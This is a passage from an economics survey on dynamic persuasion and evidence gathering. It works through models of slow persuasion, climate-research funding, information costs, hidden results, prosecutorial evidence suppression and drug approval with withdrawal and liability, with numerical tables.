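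A reform can therefore change the official incentives and still have no visible effect, if both sides continue to behave as the other expects. Clark opens with two district attorneys who adopted similar reforms, Larry Krasner in Philadelphia and Chesa Boudin in San Francisco. Arrest and conviction rates in Philadelphia showed no clear break, while enforcement in San Francisco visibly changed. The two cities differ in many other ways, so comparing them illustrates the theory but doesn't test it. A better test is whether stricter charging standards reduce the number of charges without lowering the conviction rate among charged cases, as Clark predicts.

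Clark doesn't study a third verdict, but his model suggests a risk in adding one that could give short sentences in weak cases. Prosecutors might be more willing to charge such cases, and the police would then have less reason to strengthen them.

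## Comparing one final action with persuasion that pays at every moment

In the drug and trial models, the evaluator acts once, and nobody gains from the decision before then. But investors often add money to a project or withdraw it as results come in, and governments change their policies while research continues. *Slow Persuasion*, by Escudé and Sinander, studies such cases. In its model, evidence is free, but the informer can supply it only up to a maximum speed. The evaluator chooses an action at every moment, and the informer earns a payoff that depends on the current action.

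The evaluator takes the action that is best given its current belief. In the drug model without commitment, it waits past its myopic cutoff because approval would end the research. Here research can continue after the evaluator acts, so it gains nothing by waiting.

### A planner who funds climate research

An earlier version of the paper, Escudé and Sinander's *Strategic Research Funding* (2019), illustrates this with climate policy. The informer is a social planner who decides at each moment whether to fund research. The example treats the reality of man-made climate change as the unknown state. The evaluator is the public, which decides at each moment whether to act against climate change.

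Acting costs 1/2. If climate change is real, acting brings a benefit worth 3/4 to the public and 3/2 to the social planner. The public might value the benefit less because it discounts the future at twice the planner's rate, which halves the value of the same stream of benefits. At a belief q that climate change is real, acting is worth 3q/4 − 1/2 to the public and 3q/2 − 1/2 to the planner. The public therefore acts once q reaches 2/3, but the planner wants it to act once q reaches 1/3.

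When the belief is below 2/3, the planner gets nothing, so it has nothing to lose by funding research. Above 2/3, its payoff is linear in the belief, so small movements up and down cancel out. The choice is hard at exactly 2/3, because if the planner stops funding there, the public keeps acting and the planner gets 1/2 forever. If it continues, its payoff may rise towards 1, but the belief may also fall, and then the public stops acting.

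A patient planner continues until the truth is known, while an impatient one stops at 2/3. For a prior of 50%, the two outcomes compare as follows.

| | Patient planner | Impatient planner |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs in the long run | 0 or 100% | 0 or 67% |
| Chance that the public ends up acting | 50% | 75% |
| Chance that it acts and climate change isn't real | 0 | 25% |

The public is indifferent between acting and not acting at 2/3, so it gains nothing from the impatient planner's research. The same is true of patients under informer authority.

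Escudé and Sinander connect this to a dispute between the economists Nicholas Stern, who proposed a very low discount rate for climate policy, and William Nordhaus, who favoured a much higher market rate. In Escudé and Sinander's example, the discount rate also determines how much research is worth funding.

### The value equation

Let u(q) be the payoff the informer gets at each moment while the belief is q, and let v(q) be its value, measured as an average payoff over time. An informer who will get 1 forever then has a value of 1. In the notation used for drugs, with μ′ as the speed of learning when evidence arrives as fast as possible, the equation is

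v(q) = u(q) + (μ′/r) q²(1 − q)² max{0, v″(q)}.

The value is today's payoff plus what the informer expects to gain from further evidence. The formula includes a maximum with zero because the informer can always stop. Since evidence is free, the informer supplies it at full speed when it is valuable and supplies none otherwise.

When the informer supplies evidence, the equation becomes

μ′q²(1 − q)² v″(q) = r(v(q) − u(q)).

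Where evidence is worth supplying, v is above u, so v″ is positive and v is convex. The concave envelope is a straight line there because the static prosecutor can move beliefs immediately to either end of that range. The slow informer has to wait, and meanwhile gets only the payoff from the evaluator's current actions, so its value lies below the line. In the climate example, the envelope at a prior of 50% is 0.5, while the planner's value is about 0.42 with a discount rate of 0.1 and time measured so that μ′ = 1.

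The drug company's equation is the special case in which u is a constant loss of c/r, which makes the right-hand side c + rv, as in the stopping model with discounting. The two types of model therefore have the same mathematics of learning but differ in what the informer receives while learning continues.

The equation also shows how patient the planner has to be. Below 2/3 the public doesn't act, so u is zero and the value is proportional to

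q (q/(1 − q))^(R₂ − 1),

where R₂ = ½(1 + √(1 + 4r/μ′)), as before. If the planner stops at 2/3, its value there is 1/2, and the slope just below is (9/4)(R₂ − 2/3). Just above 2/3 the slope is 3/2. When the slope below is the flatter of the two, the value has a downward-pointing kink, and by the smooth-pasting argument it pays to continue. This happens when R₂ is less than 4/3, or when r is less than 4/9 of μ′.

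If research moves the log-odds by 0.5 a year on average, the planner stops at 2/3 only if its discount rate is above 22% a year. If research is ten times slower, the limit falls to 2.2%, so Stern and Nordhaus's disagreement about the discount rate could well matter.

### The same example with one final action

To see what difference the timing makes, suppose the public can act only once, after the planner has permanently ended the research. The payoffs are otherwise the same, research is still free, and the public has to decide when the planner stops. For a prior of 50% and μ′ = 1:

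| Discount rate | Acting at every moment: planner stops at | Planner's value | One final action: planner stops at | Planner's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | never | 0.49 | 98% | 0.48 |
| 0.1 | never | 0.42 | 86% | 0.39 |
| 0.3 | never | 0.34 | 72% | 0.32 |
| 1 | 67% | 0.24 | 67% | 0.24 |

Both planners start going beyond a belief of 2/3 at the same discount rate, 4/9, because their decisions depend on the same two slopes. But the planner with one final action always stops before reaching certainty, because once the belief is above 2/3, each month of research delays climate action by a month. When the public can act at every moment, it is already acting while the research continues, so the planner loses nothing by learning more.

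A regulator that could approve a drug provisionally while trials continued, and withdraw it after bad results, would be closer to the model with continuous action. It would also have less reason to accept weak evidence in order to avoid delay.

### Comparing the models line by line

| | One final action (Henry and Ottaviani) | Action at every moment (Escudé and Sinander) |
|---|---|---|
| Informer's payoff during learning | A loss of c per unit of time | Whatever the evaluator's current action brings |
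| Informer's payoff after learning ends | A single payment on approval | The same kind of payoff as before, now constant |
| Cost of evidence | Money and delay | Delay only |
| Evaluator's action | Final | Reversible at any time |
| Stopping | Permanent | The informer may resume, but has no reason to |
| Can the evaluator get more evidence by waiting? | Yes, unless the informer can apply only once | No, because the informer responds only to the belief |
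| Would the informer gain by committing to a plan for the evidence? | No | No |

The last row concerns only the plan for supplying evidence. Henry and Ottaviani note that their informer does benefit from being able to apply only once. Escudé and Sinander point out that commitment over time helps the informer in models where the evaluator can end the game.

The evaluator can benefit from commitment in both types of model. The impatient planner stops at 2/3, where the public gains nothing. If the public could promise not to act below 80%, the planner would have to continue to 80%, where acting is worth 0.1 to the public. The reasoning is the same as for a regulator that commits to an approval standard, though Escudé and Sinander don't study promises by the public.

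### Patience with two actions

The planner's patience determines where it stops in the climate example, but patience doesn't affect the stopping point in Henry and Ottaviani's model if research is free and the evaluator can't ask for more research.

The drug company faces no trade-off. Gathering more evidence can't hurt it while the evidence is below the evaluator's cutoff and can't help it once the evidence reaches the cutoff, so it stops there however impatient it is.

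In this case it doesn't matter whether the evaluator acts once or at every moment. A company that gets nothing before approval is in the same position whether approval brings a single payment of 1 or a steady income worth 1.

Escudé and Sinander's 2019 version gives another example of such an informer. An attorney general who favours the president's party can open an investigation into the president and close it at any time, and the findings become public as they arrive. Suppose voters support the party unless they think the president is more than 50% likely to be guilty. If they think guilt is 40% likely, the attorney general won't open an investigation. If they think it is 70% likely, the attorney general will investigate and close the case if their estimate falls to 50%, which has a 60% chance of happening. A more patient attorney general would do the same.

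### How a third action or a concern for the truth changes this

Patience matters if the informer can get a moderate payoff that more evidence might either increase or eliminate. In the climate example, this happens because the planner's payoff from action depends on the state. A third action has the same effect even if the informer doesn't care about the state.

In Escudé and Sinander's three-action example, the informer's payoff is 0 below a belief of 1/2, 1 from 1/2 to 3/4, and 3 from 3/4 upwards. These payoffs could represent an investor contributing nothing, a little or a lot. At 1/2, the informer can stop and receive 1 forever. If it continues, the belief has a 2/3 chance of reaching 3/4 before it falls to zero, so the long-run average payoff is 2. But the belief may first spend a long time below 1/2, where the investor contributes nothing.

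With μ′ = 1 and repeated contributions, the informer continues if its discount rate is below about 1.8 and otherwise stops at a belief of 1/2. If the investor instead makes a single contribution at the end, the limit falls to about 1.03. The informer is less willing to continue in this case because it gets nothing while it waits, whereas with repeated contributions it gets 1 whenever the belief is between 1/2 and 3/4.

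The hiring committee chair in Brocas and Carrillo's model also had to choose between settling for a middle outcome and continuing. That choice depended only on the payoffs, because the chair lost nothing by delaying.

### Verdicts as actions

Escudé and Sinander write that Siegel and Strulovici's setting has properties similar to those of their own model with two or three actions. Acquittal and conviction are the two actions, and the extra verdict with a shorter sentence adds a third. The planner's welfare also depends on whether the defendant is guilty, as in the climate example.

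The two problems are similar in how welfare changes with the belief. In Siegel and Strulovici's example with two verdicts, welfare has a kink at a belief of 1/3 but no jump. If evidence were free and the court could revise its sentence at every moment, the planner would keep gathering evidence until the truth was known, whatever its discount rate. It would never have to risk a sudden loss of welfare.

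The third verdict creates a jump at 1/3, so an impatient planner might stop there. In this hypothetical version with revisable sentences, the planner stops there if its discount rate is above about 2.4 times μ′. If the log-odds move by 0.5 a year, that threshold is over 100% a year, so in practice the planner would stop only if evidence arrived very slowly.

In the earlier calculation for three verdicts, the planner stopped over a range of beliefs above 1/3 because evidence was costly. When evidence is free and sentences can be revised, the planner stops only at exactly 1/3. Just above that belief, it can continue without risk and stop if the belief falls to 1/3.

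With discounting, the planner in Siegel and Strulovici's model gains by delaying a verdict. Revisable sentences would also remove this problem. If welfare accrues at every moment, delay no longer avoids the loss from treating a defendant wrongly.

### What slower evidence does

In both types of model, the informer's value rises towards the concave envelope as frictions disappear. In Escudé and Sinander's model, evidence is already free, so this happens as evidence arrives faster relative to the discount rate (Corollary 1). The final beliefs also approach those in the static model (Proposition 3), though in some cases without ever reaching them.

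Frictions can also reduce how much evidence the informer provides in total. When evidence arrives more slowly, the informer could provide the same amount over a longer period, but Escudé and Sinander prove that it never chooses to provide more and may provide less (Proposition 2). If the informer's payoff jumps at some belief, full disclosure becomes impossible once evidence is slow enough (Proposition 4).

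So faster research can help the evaluator as well as the informer. In the climate example, the public gains nothing if research is too slow for the planner to go beyond 2/3, but it benefits if research is fast enough that the planner continues until the truth is known. Under informer authority, however, faster research doesn't raise the evaluator's expected payoff.

The effect of very slow research depends on whether it costs money. If research has a fixed yearly cost, slowing it down enough makes the cost ratio κ very large, and the drug company never starts. If research is free, the climate planner funds it however slow it is, because the planner has nothing to lose while the belief is below 2/3. The belief still ends up at 0 or 2/3, but it takes so long to get there that the planner's value at a prior of 50% is close to zero.

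### When the two sides start from different beliefs

So far the informer and the evaluator have shared a prior. Escudé and Sinander also study two sides that want the same thing in each state but start with different beliefs about which state is likely. This could describe an organisation whose contracts align everyone's interests but whose members still disagree about the evidence.

Both sides see the same evidence, so the ratio of their odds never changes. Suppose the planner's prior is 50% and the public's is 20%. The planner's odds are 1 to 1 and the public's are 1 to 4, so the public's odds will always be a quarter of the planner's. If the public now shares the planner's preferences, it will act when its own belief reaches 1/3, or odds of 1 to 2. The planner's odds are then 2 to 1, a belief of 2/3, so the difference in priors reproduces the original example exactly.

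In the static model, such a disagreement does no harm, because the planner reveals the truth immediately and the two sides then agree on what to do. When evidence is slow, they have to make decisions before they agree. Escudé and Sinander prove that any difference in priors prevents full disclosure if evidence is slow enough, as long as at least two actions are each best at some belief (Proposition 5). In the 2019 version, they also show that a patient enough informer still keeps providing evidence until the truth is known, if information is valuable to it.

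The planner is better off if the public's prior is closer to its own (Proposition 6). With μ′ = 1 and a planner's prior of 50%:

| Public's prior | Planner's belief when the public acts | Planner's value, discount rate 0.1 | Planner's value, discount rate 1 | Planner stops early if its discount rate is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| 33% | 50% | 0.44 | 0.29 | 2 |
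| 50% | 33% | 0.45 | 0.32 | never stops early |

A patient planner loses little from the disagreement, since the evidence will eventually settle it. An impatient planner facing a public with a 20% prior loses about a quarter of its value. Contracts that align interests in each state are therefore not always enough to get an organisation to investigate a question fully.

### Kinks and viscosity solutions

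When the planner stops at 2/3, its value has a corner there. At a discount rate of 1, the slope is about 2.14 just below 2/3 and 1.5 just above. The value equation includes v″, the rate at which the slope changes, which doesn't exist at a corner. The equation therefore can't hold at 2/3 in the ordinary sense, although it describes the planner's problem correctly on either side.

Escudé and Sinander deal with this by using *viscosity solutions*, which the mathematicians Michael Crandall and Pierre-Louis Lions introduced in 1983. The idea is to test the equation with smooth curves that touch the value function at the corner:

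- If a smooth curve touches the value from above, the value must be no greater than the right-hand side of the equation, with the curve's v″ in place of the missing one.
- If a smooth curve touches the value from below, the value must be no less than the right-hand side. Where the payoff jumps, this test uses the lower of the payoffs on either side.

At 2/3 the corner points upwards, so a straight line can touch it from above. A straight line has no curvature, so the value there can't exceed the payoff from stopping. It can't be lower either, because the planner can always stop. The two must therefore be equal, which confirms that the planner stops at 2/3. No smooth curve can touch the corner from below, so the other test holds automatically.

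The value cannot have a corner that points downwards, like the bottom of a V, because smooth curves with as much curvature as you like could touch it from below, and the value would then be infinite. This is another form of the smooth-pasting argument, since the informer would gain by continuing at such a corner. It also explains why the patient planner's value is smooth at 2/3 even though its payoff jumps there.

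The standard theory assumed that the payoff changes continuously with the belief. Escudé and Sinander extended it to payoffs that jump, which they needed because the evaluator switches abruptly from one action to another. Henry and Ottaviani's problem is simple enough to solve without these methods.

### Which costs of information sequential sampling can reproduce

Economists often skip the process of learning and assume that someone simply chooses how informative a signal to buy. The earlier result from Morris and Strack gives the price that makes this equivalent to Wald's problem, namely κ times the expected change in L. They also prove a converse for two states (Theorem 1). Suppose the price of information is the average, over the final beliefs, of some smooth curve ψ that bends upwards, minus its value at the prior. Then sequential sampling reproduces this price if each moment of research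 at a belief of q costs

c(q) = μ′q²(1 − q)² ψ″(q).

A constant cost per unit of time gives κL. Another common choice is to base the cost on the expected fall in *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. The research cost is then μ′q(1 − q), which shrinks as the belief q approaches 0 or 1. A day of research at a belief of 95% costs about a fifth as much as a day at 50%.

The two prices give very different answers about how much certainty is worth buying. Starting from 50%, with κ = 1 for the constant cost:

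| Final beliefs | Price with a constant research cost | Entropy price |
|---|---|---|
| 5% or 95% | 2.65 | 0.49 |
| 1% or 99% | 4.50 | 0.64 |
| 0.1% or 99.9% | 6.89 | 0.69 |
| Complete certainty | infinite | 0.69 |

With the entropy price, someone may gather evidence until they are completely certain, which doesn't happen with a constant cost. Morris and Strack suggest that costs that fall as certainty grows may suit mental effort but seem less natural for gathering physical evidence. A clinical trial doesn't become cheaper because everyone already expects it to succeed, so the constant cost is the better assumption for drug approval.

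The equivalence covers costs that add up without discounting. The expected cost then depends only on the final belief. In *Slow Persuasion*, the informer also cares which beliefs are held along the way and when, so a cost based only on final beliefs cannot replace the dynamic problem.

A similar issue arises in *Best Garbling is No Garbling* (2025), where the evaluator acts once but the informer's cost rises more than proportionally with delay. Of two plans with the same average duration, one that sometimes takes very long can therefore cost more. The informer can also blur the evidence before passing it on, but the best plan, as the title indicates, is to pass it on unchanged.

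The equivalence is also weaker with more than two states. Suppose a drug's effect could be 0, 1 or 2. A specially designed test could make an effect of 1 less likely without changing the odds between 0 and 2. A trial that tracks a running score can't do this, because the odds between 0 and 2 stay the same only if the average result is exactly 1, which makes an effect of 1 more likely. Morris and Strack describe which final beliefs remain possible and show that the price formula still applies to them. Effects that are closer together cost more to tell apart, and halving the distance between two effects quadruples the cost of the same shift in the odds between them.

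## Checking what the basic model leaves out

In Henry and Ottaviani's model, the informer can only continue gathering evidence or stop. It passes on every result as it arrives and always runs the same kind of trial. The evaluator waits for an application, and its approval is final. Many real institutions don't fit at least one of these assumptions, and other models show which conclusions then change.

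### When the informer can filter the evidence

An informer might give the evaluator summaries instead of full data, or save up results and release them in batches. *Best Garbling is No Garbling* finds that such an informer usually does best by passing the evidence on unchanged. This result assumes that the informer commits to a filtering rule in advance and that the evaluator understands it.

The main reason is that no filter can produce a given set of final beliefs faster on average than full openness. In the running example without discounting, every month of research costs the same, so only the average time matters and the company never gains by filtering.

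If each month costs more than the last, an unpredictable duration raises the expected cost, but an open informer can make the duration more predictable by changing its stopping standards over time. The paper proves (Theorem 4.2) that filtering still can't do better than openness, provided that the evaluator never learns more by any date than full openness would have allowed by then.

One of the paper's examples violates this condition. The evaluator starts with a 50% belief in the good state and approves once that belief reaches just under two thirds. The informer loses nothing by delaying for a year but loses a great deal soon after that, so it in effect has a deadline. It stays silent all year and then quickly reveals only whether the evidence as a whole favours the good state. Half the time the evidence does, and the evaluator's belief rises to two thirds.

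An open informer wins approval by the end of the year only if the belief reaches the cutoff during the year. With the same evidence, that happens about 43% of the time. An informer who filters does better because a year that ends with the belief at 55% produces the same favourable report as one that ends at 85%, and the evaluator can respond only to the average. Checking for filtering is therefore most useful when an evaluator sees a one-line summary just before a deadline.

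### When the informer learns in private

In the deadline example, the informer gains by knowing more than it has revealed. *Persuading while Learning* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2025) studies this advantage. Its informer receives free evidence in every period, whether or not it shares that evidence. The motivating example is a government that wants people to take a new vaccine early and keeps receiving data on how well it works. The government commits in advance to a rule for what it will reveal.

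Their main example has two periods and a prior of 50%. People adopt the product if they are at least 72% sure that it is good. The first signal is right 75% of the time and the second 80%. The informer has these options:

| Plan | Adoption in period 1 | Adoption in period 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal everything | 50% | 0 |
| Persuade as many as possible now | 53% | 0 |
| Persuade some now and some later | 33% | 29% |
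| Stay silent, then persuade as many as possible | 0 | 64% |

The informer benefits from staying silent about the first signal because two good signals together raise its belief to 92%, well above what people need to adopt. It can recommend adoption in those cases and in many cases with mixed signals, and the average belief across them is still 72%. If people had seen the first signal, the informer couldn't have combined the cases this way.

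The best plan depends on how much the informer values adoption in period 2 relative to period 1. It should persuade as many people as possible immediately if this relative value is below about 0.69, and stay silent at first if it is above about 0.955. (Arieli and colleagues put the lower limit at 0.618 and the period 1 share in the middle plan at 25/58, or 43%. Both figures appear to be errors, because solving their example again gives the numbers used here.)

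A more accurate second signal doesn't always make waiting more attractive. If the second signal reveals the truth, total adoption is 69% whether the informer persuades people early or late, so the informer gains nothing by waiting.

Under informer authority, the company applies as soon as it can win, but an informer with private evidence may hold back even when it could already persuade some people. However, Arieli and colleagues also prove that an impatient enough informer reveals everything until adoption if its belief moves up or down one step at a time. This case is the closest to Henry and Ottaviani's because the belief can't jump far past the cutoff and leave a surplus to combine with weaker cases.

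### When the informer can choose the experiment

A company often has a choice of studies. It could run a safety study that will probably find nothing wrong, or a long-shot study that will probably fail but would settle the matter if it succeeded. In *Keeping the Listener Engaged*, the informer makes this choice at every moment. News arrives in sudden pieces, and the informer picks the belief that a piece of news would lead to. If the current belief is q and the news would move it to q′, the news arrives at the rate

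λq(1 − q)/|q′ − q|,

where λ measures the informer's capacity for research. More dramatic news is rarer.

The informer has three main strategies:

- It can look for proof that the state is bad. As long as none turns up, the belief slowly rises.
- It can look for good news that would win approval immediately. As long as none turns up, the belief slowly falls.
- It can divide its effort equally between the two. The belief then stays where it is until one kind of news arrives.

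Looking for bad news and dividing the effort give the same chance of approval, because both end at either zero or the approval standard. They differ in how long they take. From a prior of 30%, with time measured so that λ = 1, the averages are:

| Approval standard | Chance of approval | Looking for bad news | Dividing the effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 0.88 | 1.43 |
| 99% | 30% | 2.33 | 1.99 |

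Looking for bad news reaches a nearby standard quickly but approaches certainty slowly. Looking only for good news can waste an opportunity, because the evaluator may lose patience and reject while the belief is still above zero. The informer sometimes looks for good news as a last resort, when the evaluator is about to reject anyway.

The choice of experiment therefore affects how fast persuasion works, but has little effect on the final outcome when research costs almost nothing. The paper differs more from Henry and Ottaviani in assuming that listening is costly for the evaluator, who can stop listening at any time.

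### Why a listener might stay or leave

The evaluator gains nothing on average from approval at its myopic cutoff, so it won't pay to listen to an informer who plans to stop there. The informer has to offer more. Suppose the informer looks for bad news and both sides pay 0.1 per unit of time. In the running example, with a prior of 30%, the evaluator's payoffs are:

| Informer stops at | Chance of approval | Evaluator's gain from approvals | Cost of listening | Net payoff |
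|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 0 | 0.07 | −0.07 |
| 55% | 55% | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| 60% | 50% | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.31 |

The informer would like to promise to continue research to 55% and then stop at 50%. It can't bind itself to that promise, but the evaluator's expectations can keep it researching to 55%. If the informer pauses at 50%, an evaluator who expects research to resume shortly will wait. The pause gains the informer nothing, so it continues to 55%.

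Pessimism can sustain itself in the same way. If the evaluator expects too little evidence to be worth its time, it decides immediately. The informer then has only an instant to win approval, so it looks for news that would only just bring the evaluator to 50%. Such news isn't worth listening to, as the evaluator expected. This outcome is possible however low the cost is (Theorem 1).

When costs are low enough, the informer's chance of approval can also be almost anything between the 30% it would get by revealing the truth and the 60% it would get in the static model (Theorem 2). Henry and Ottaviani's no-commitment game, by contrast, has only one equilibrium in which behaviour depends on the current belief. This is because their informer cannot pause. It must either research or give up, so the evaluator can force it to continue. *Keeping the Listener Engaged* argues that their model would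 also have many equilibria if the informer could pause, even though it has only one kind of trial.

If a company can suspend its research and restart it later, the no-commitment standard calculated earlier is only one possibility. To predict the standard, you would also need to know what each side expects of the other.

### When the informer wants the evaluator to wait

So far the informer has wanted a quick approval, but a company whose product is already on sale may want to delay its withdrawal. The regulator can withdraw the product without an application, so the company has to give it a reason to wait. According to *Best Garbling is No Garbling*, Orlov, Skrzypacz and Zryumov found that a biased informer can do best by disclosing everything after a delay, because the evaluator will wait for the information.

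*Persuasion and Optimal Stopping* (Koh, Sanguanmoo and Zhong, 2026) gives a general method for problems where the evaluator chooses when to act. The informer can release any information at any speed and commits to a plan. In principle, the informer has to make sure the evaluator is willing to wait after every sequence of messages meant to keep it waiting.

The problem becomes simpler if a single instruction, "wait", replaces every message after which the evaluator would have waited. The evaluator will still wait, because it knows less and so has less reason to act. The informer then chooses how likely each combination of final belief and stopping time should be. At each moment, following the plan must be worth at least as much to an evaluator who is still waiting as acting immediately on the average belief across the cases where it would still be waiting.

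Suppose the regulator gets 1 for the right decision and 0 for the wrong one, and loses 0.1 for each month it waits. It thinks the product has a 30% chance of being good, so rejecting it now has a 70% chance of being right. Learning the truth would raise this to 100%, a gain of 0.3, so the regulator will wait up to three months on average to learn it.

The company could reveal the truth after exactly three months, or it could do so at a random time, with a constant chance of disclosure. Until it does, the expected wait under the random plan is always three more months. The company prefers the fixed date if it dislikes uncertainty about timing and the random one if it likes that uncertainty. Koh and colleagues show that the informer's attitude to this risk affects the best plan in general (Theorems 3 and 4).

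The fixed date has a weakness if the company can't commit. After two months of silence the regulator's belief is still 30%, so the company could go back on its word and ask for another three months. It can avoid this problem by releasing partial evidence along the way:

| Month | Regulator's belief that the product is good | Longest further wait it would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 3 months |
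| 1 | 20% or 80% | 2 months |
| 2 | 10% or 90% | 1 month |
| 3 | 0 or 100% | none |

The regulator is always barely willing to wait for the remaining time, so the company cannot extend the wait. News can still reverse the regulator's opinion, for instance from 20% in the first month to 90% in the second. Koh and colleagues call this kind of disclosure "suspense generation" and its surprises "plot twists".

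In this example the regulator always makes the right decision, whereas under informer authority half of the approved drugs are bad. But the regulator's average payoff is still 0.7, the same as if it had decided at the start, because the loss from delay offsets the gain from learning the truth.

Koh and colleagues put no limit on how fast information can arrive. In *Best Garbling is No Garbling*, evidence arrives gradually, and the paper adds to its model an evaluator who is worse off the longer it waits. If the informer can't save up evidence and release it faster than it arrived, both sides do at least as well when the informer shows everything at full speed and then announces that it has finished (Theorem 6.6).

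### When the informer can hide results

Henry and Ottaviani's results still hold when research is private if the company can prove what it found and the evaluator can see how long the research lasted. The second condition fails when a company can run trials in secret. With a 30% prior, a drug that passes one conventional pivotal trial has a 94% chance of working, by the earlier calculation. If the company secretly runs five such trials and shows only the best, a useless drug has about a 12% chance of passing at least one, and the actual chance that a drug with a passing result works falls to 78%.

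In *Covert learning and disclosure*, Escudé (2026) shows how suspicion of hidden research can hurt an informer who investigates for free and in secret, and who can prove only certain kinds of claim.

In his example, the informer's payoffs are 0, 1 and 3, as in the earlier investor example, but the investor now contributes a little once the belief reaches 40% and a lot once it reaches 80%. The prior is 25%.

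| What the evaluator can check | Final beliefs | Informer's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The whole investigation | 0 or 80% | 0.94 |
| Only a claim of "at least 50%" | 0 or 50% | 0.50 |
| Claims of "at least 50%" and "at least 90%" | 0 or 90% | 0.83 |

When the informer can prove only that its belief is at least 50%, it would like the investor to think it investigates until its belief reaches 80%. But if the investor thought this, the informer could secretly stop at 70%, 60% or even 50%, make the same claim and succeed more often. The investor therefore treats the claim as meaning exactly 50%, and the informer has no reason to look for stronger evidence.

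The informer benefits here from being able to prove a stronger claim, even though it then has to find stronger evidence. In equilibrium, the informer hides nothing because it learns only what it can credibly pass on.

In the running example with free research, suppose a company can prove only that its drug has at least a 70% chance of working. It then has to research until the belief reaches 70%, although the evaluator would approve at 50%. The company wins approval for 43% of drugs instead of 60%, and the evaluator's expected payoff rises from zero to about 0.69. Rules about what counts as proof can therefore raise the approval standard even if the evaluator hasn't promised to reject weaker applications.

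### When prosecutors suppress evidence

The prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model has to report what he finds, an assumption they defend by citing the *Brady* ruling. *Evidence Suppression by Prosecutors* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2018) describes how that ruling failed to protect John Thompson, who spent 14 years on death row in Louisiana for murder. Less than a month before his scheduled execution, a private investigator came across blood evidence that prosecutors had suppressed in a separate robbery case against him. A retrial later cleared him of the murder.

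In their model, a prosecutor who finds proof of innocence can disclose it or hide it. Hiding it wins a conviction, which is worth g to his career, but he also bears a moral cost that differs between prosecutors. The defendant may find the evidence later, with probability d. The prosecutor then loses the conviction, and a judge decides whether to investigate him. If j is the chance that she does, p the chance that she proves misconduct and k the penalty, the prosecutor hides the evidence when his moral cost is below

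(1 − d)g − d × j × p × k.

Suppose a conviction is worth 10 and the penalty is 20. The defendant finds the evidence 20% of the time, the judge investigates 30% of those cases, and half of her investigations succeed. A prosecutor who hides the evidence then faces the penalty only 3% of the time, so he hides it if his moral cost is below 7.4. With no penalty, the threshold would be 8.

If judges keep investigating at the same rate, doubling the penalty lowers the figure to 6.8. Doubling the defendant's chance of finding the evidence lowers it to 4.8, because the prosecutor becomes more likely both to lose the conviction and to face a penalty. With these numbers, giving defendants better access to police and laboratory files would lower the figure more than harsher punishment would.

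Judges can't eliminate suppression, because investigating is burdensome for them too. If no prosecutor ever hid evidence, no judge would investigate, and some prosecutors would then start hiding it. Daughety and Reinganum prove that there is exactly one equilibrium, which always includes some suppression (Proposition 1). Suppression is less likely when two prosecutors both see the evidence, since either can disclose it. But when a team of prosecutors can choose privately how to share information, it leaves the evidence with one person.

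A court should therefore draw a weaker conclusion when the prosecution discloses nothing in the defendant's favour. Suppose 20 of every 100 defendants are innocent, and prosecutors find proof of innocence for half of them. With full disclosure, the court convicts the other 90 defendants, of whom 10 are innocent. If prosecutors hide the proof in 4 of those 10 cases, the court convicts 94, of whom 14 are innocent.

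Stricter disclosure rules can also affect when prosecutors stop searching. Daughety and Reinganum cite Garoupa and Rizzolli's argument that a prosecutor who must disclose everything may avoid looking for evidence that could help the defendant. In Thompson's case, the prosecution appears to have chosen not to find out his blood type, which didn't match the evidence.

### When the regulator can withdraw approval

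Regulators can often withdraw a product that turns out to be harmful. Henry and colleagues add this possibility to the approval model. Research before launch still costs money. After launch, people keep learning from the product's use at no direct cost, though usually under less controlled conditions and at a different speed. The planner now also needs a standard for withdrawal, which lies between the two standards for research (Proposition 1).

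To apply this to the running example, suppose that a good drug is worth 5 to society if it stays on the market forever, and a bad one costs society 3. With a discount rate of 0.1, that is a gain of 0.5 or a loss of 0.3 per unit of time. Trials have a cost ratio of 0.5, and time is measured so that μ′ = 1 during trials. The planner's best standards are roughly:

| | Approval is final | Withdrawal possible, learning a tenth as fast after launch | Withdrawal possible, learning equally fast after launch |
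|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up research at | 13% | 12% | no research |
| Approves at | 70% | 57% | 5% |
| Withdraws at | never | 19% | 5% |
| Value at a prior of 30% | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.98 |

The planner approves on weaker evidence because it can later withdraw a bad drug. It also keeps a drug on the market when its chance of being good is well below the myopic cutoff of 37.5%, because withdrawal would end the learning that sales provide. If people learn as much from sales as from trials, the planner skips trials, because a trial costs 0.5 per unit of time and the harm from selling a bad drug is only 0.3.

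That last case is unrealistic for most medicines. Henry and colleagues note that drugs are hard to monitor after launch, and withdrawal can't undo harm such as the birth defects that thalidomide caused. But where regulators can monitor a product well and withdraw it quickly, a model that treats approval as final overstates how much evidence they should require before approval.

### Liability and the timing of withdrawal

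Without regulation, a company that earns the same from good and bad drugs would launch immediately and never withdraw. Making the company pay for harm might correct this, but the right amount is hard to find when a good drug benefits other people far more than it benefits the company.

Suppose the company earns 1 from permanent sales whether the drug is good or bad, and learning after launch is a tenth as fast as in trials. If the company bears the full social loss of 3 from a bad drug, it withdraws the drug once the belief that it is good falls to about 53%, while the planner would wait until 19%. The company withdraws too soon because it gains much less than society does from keeping a good drug on the market.

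A smaller payment can correct the withdrawal decision. If liability leaves the company with a loss of 0.6 from a bad drug, its gains and losses are both a fifth of society's, and it withdraws at 19%. But because it still pays the full cost of trials and has only a fifth of society's stake in the result, it would launch a drug with a 30% prior without testing it.

Henry and colleagues show that the planner should accept some error in the timing of withdrawal to improve decisions before launch. The planner should reduce liability when the prior is low, to encourage research, and increase it when the prior is high, to discourage the company from launching too early.

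A regulator could instead order withdrawal at 19% and impose no liability. The company keeps its profits until it has to withdraw the drug, which makes research more rewarding. It also has a reason to test longer before launch, because a drug that starts well above 19% is likely to stay on the market longer. If research is cheap enough, the company launches later than it would if it faced liability and the withdrawal point were the same.

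When the regulator controls both approval and withdrawal, the best combination of standards and liability depends on how much a good product benefits people other than the company. If this benefit is small, the regulator should use the planner's standards and add liability to discourage excessive research. If it is large, the regulator should remove liability and set lenient standards for both approval and withdrawal. Henry and colleagues apply this to COVID-19 vaccines, for which several governments agreed to protect manufacturers from legal claims.

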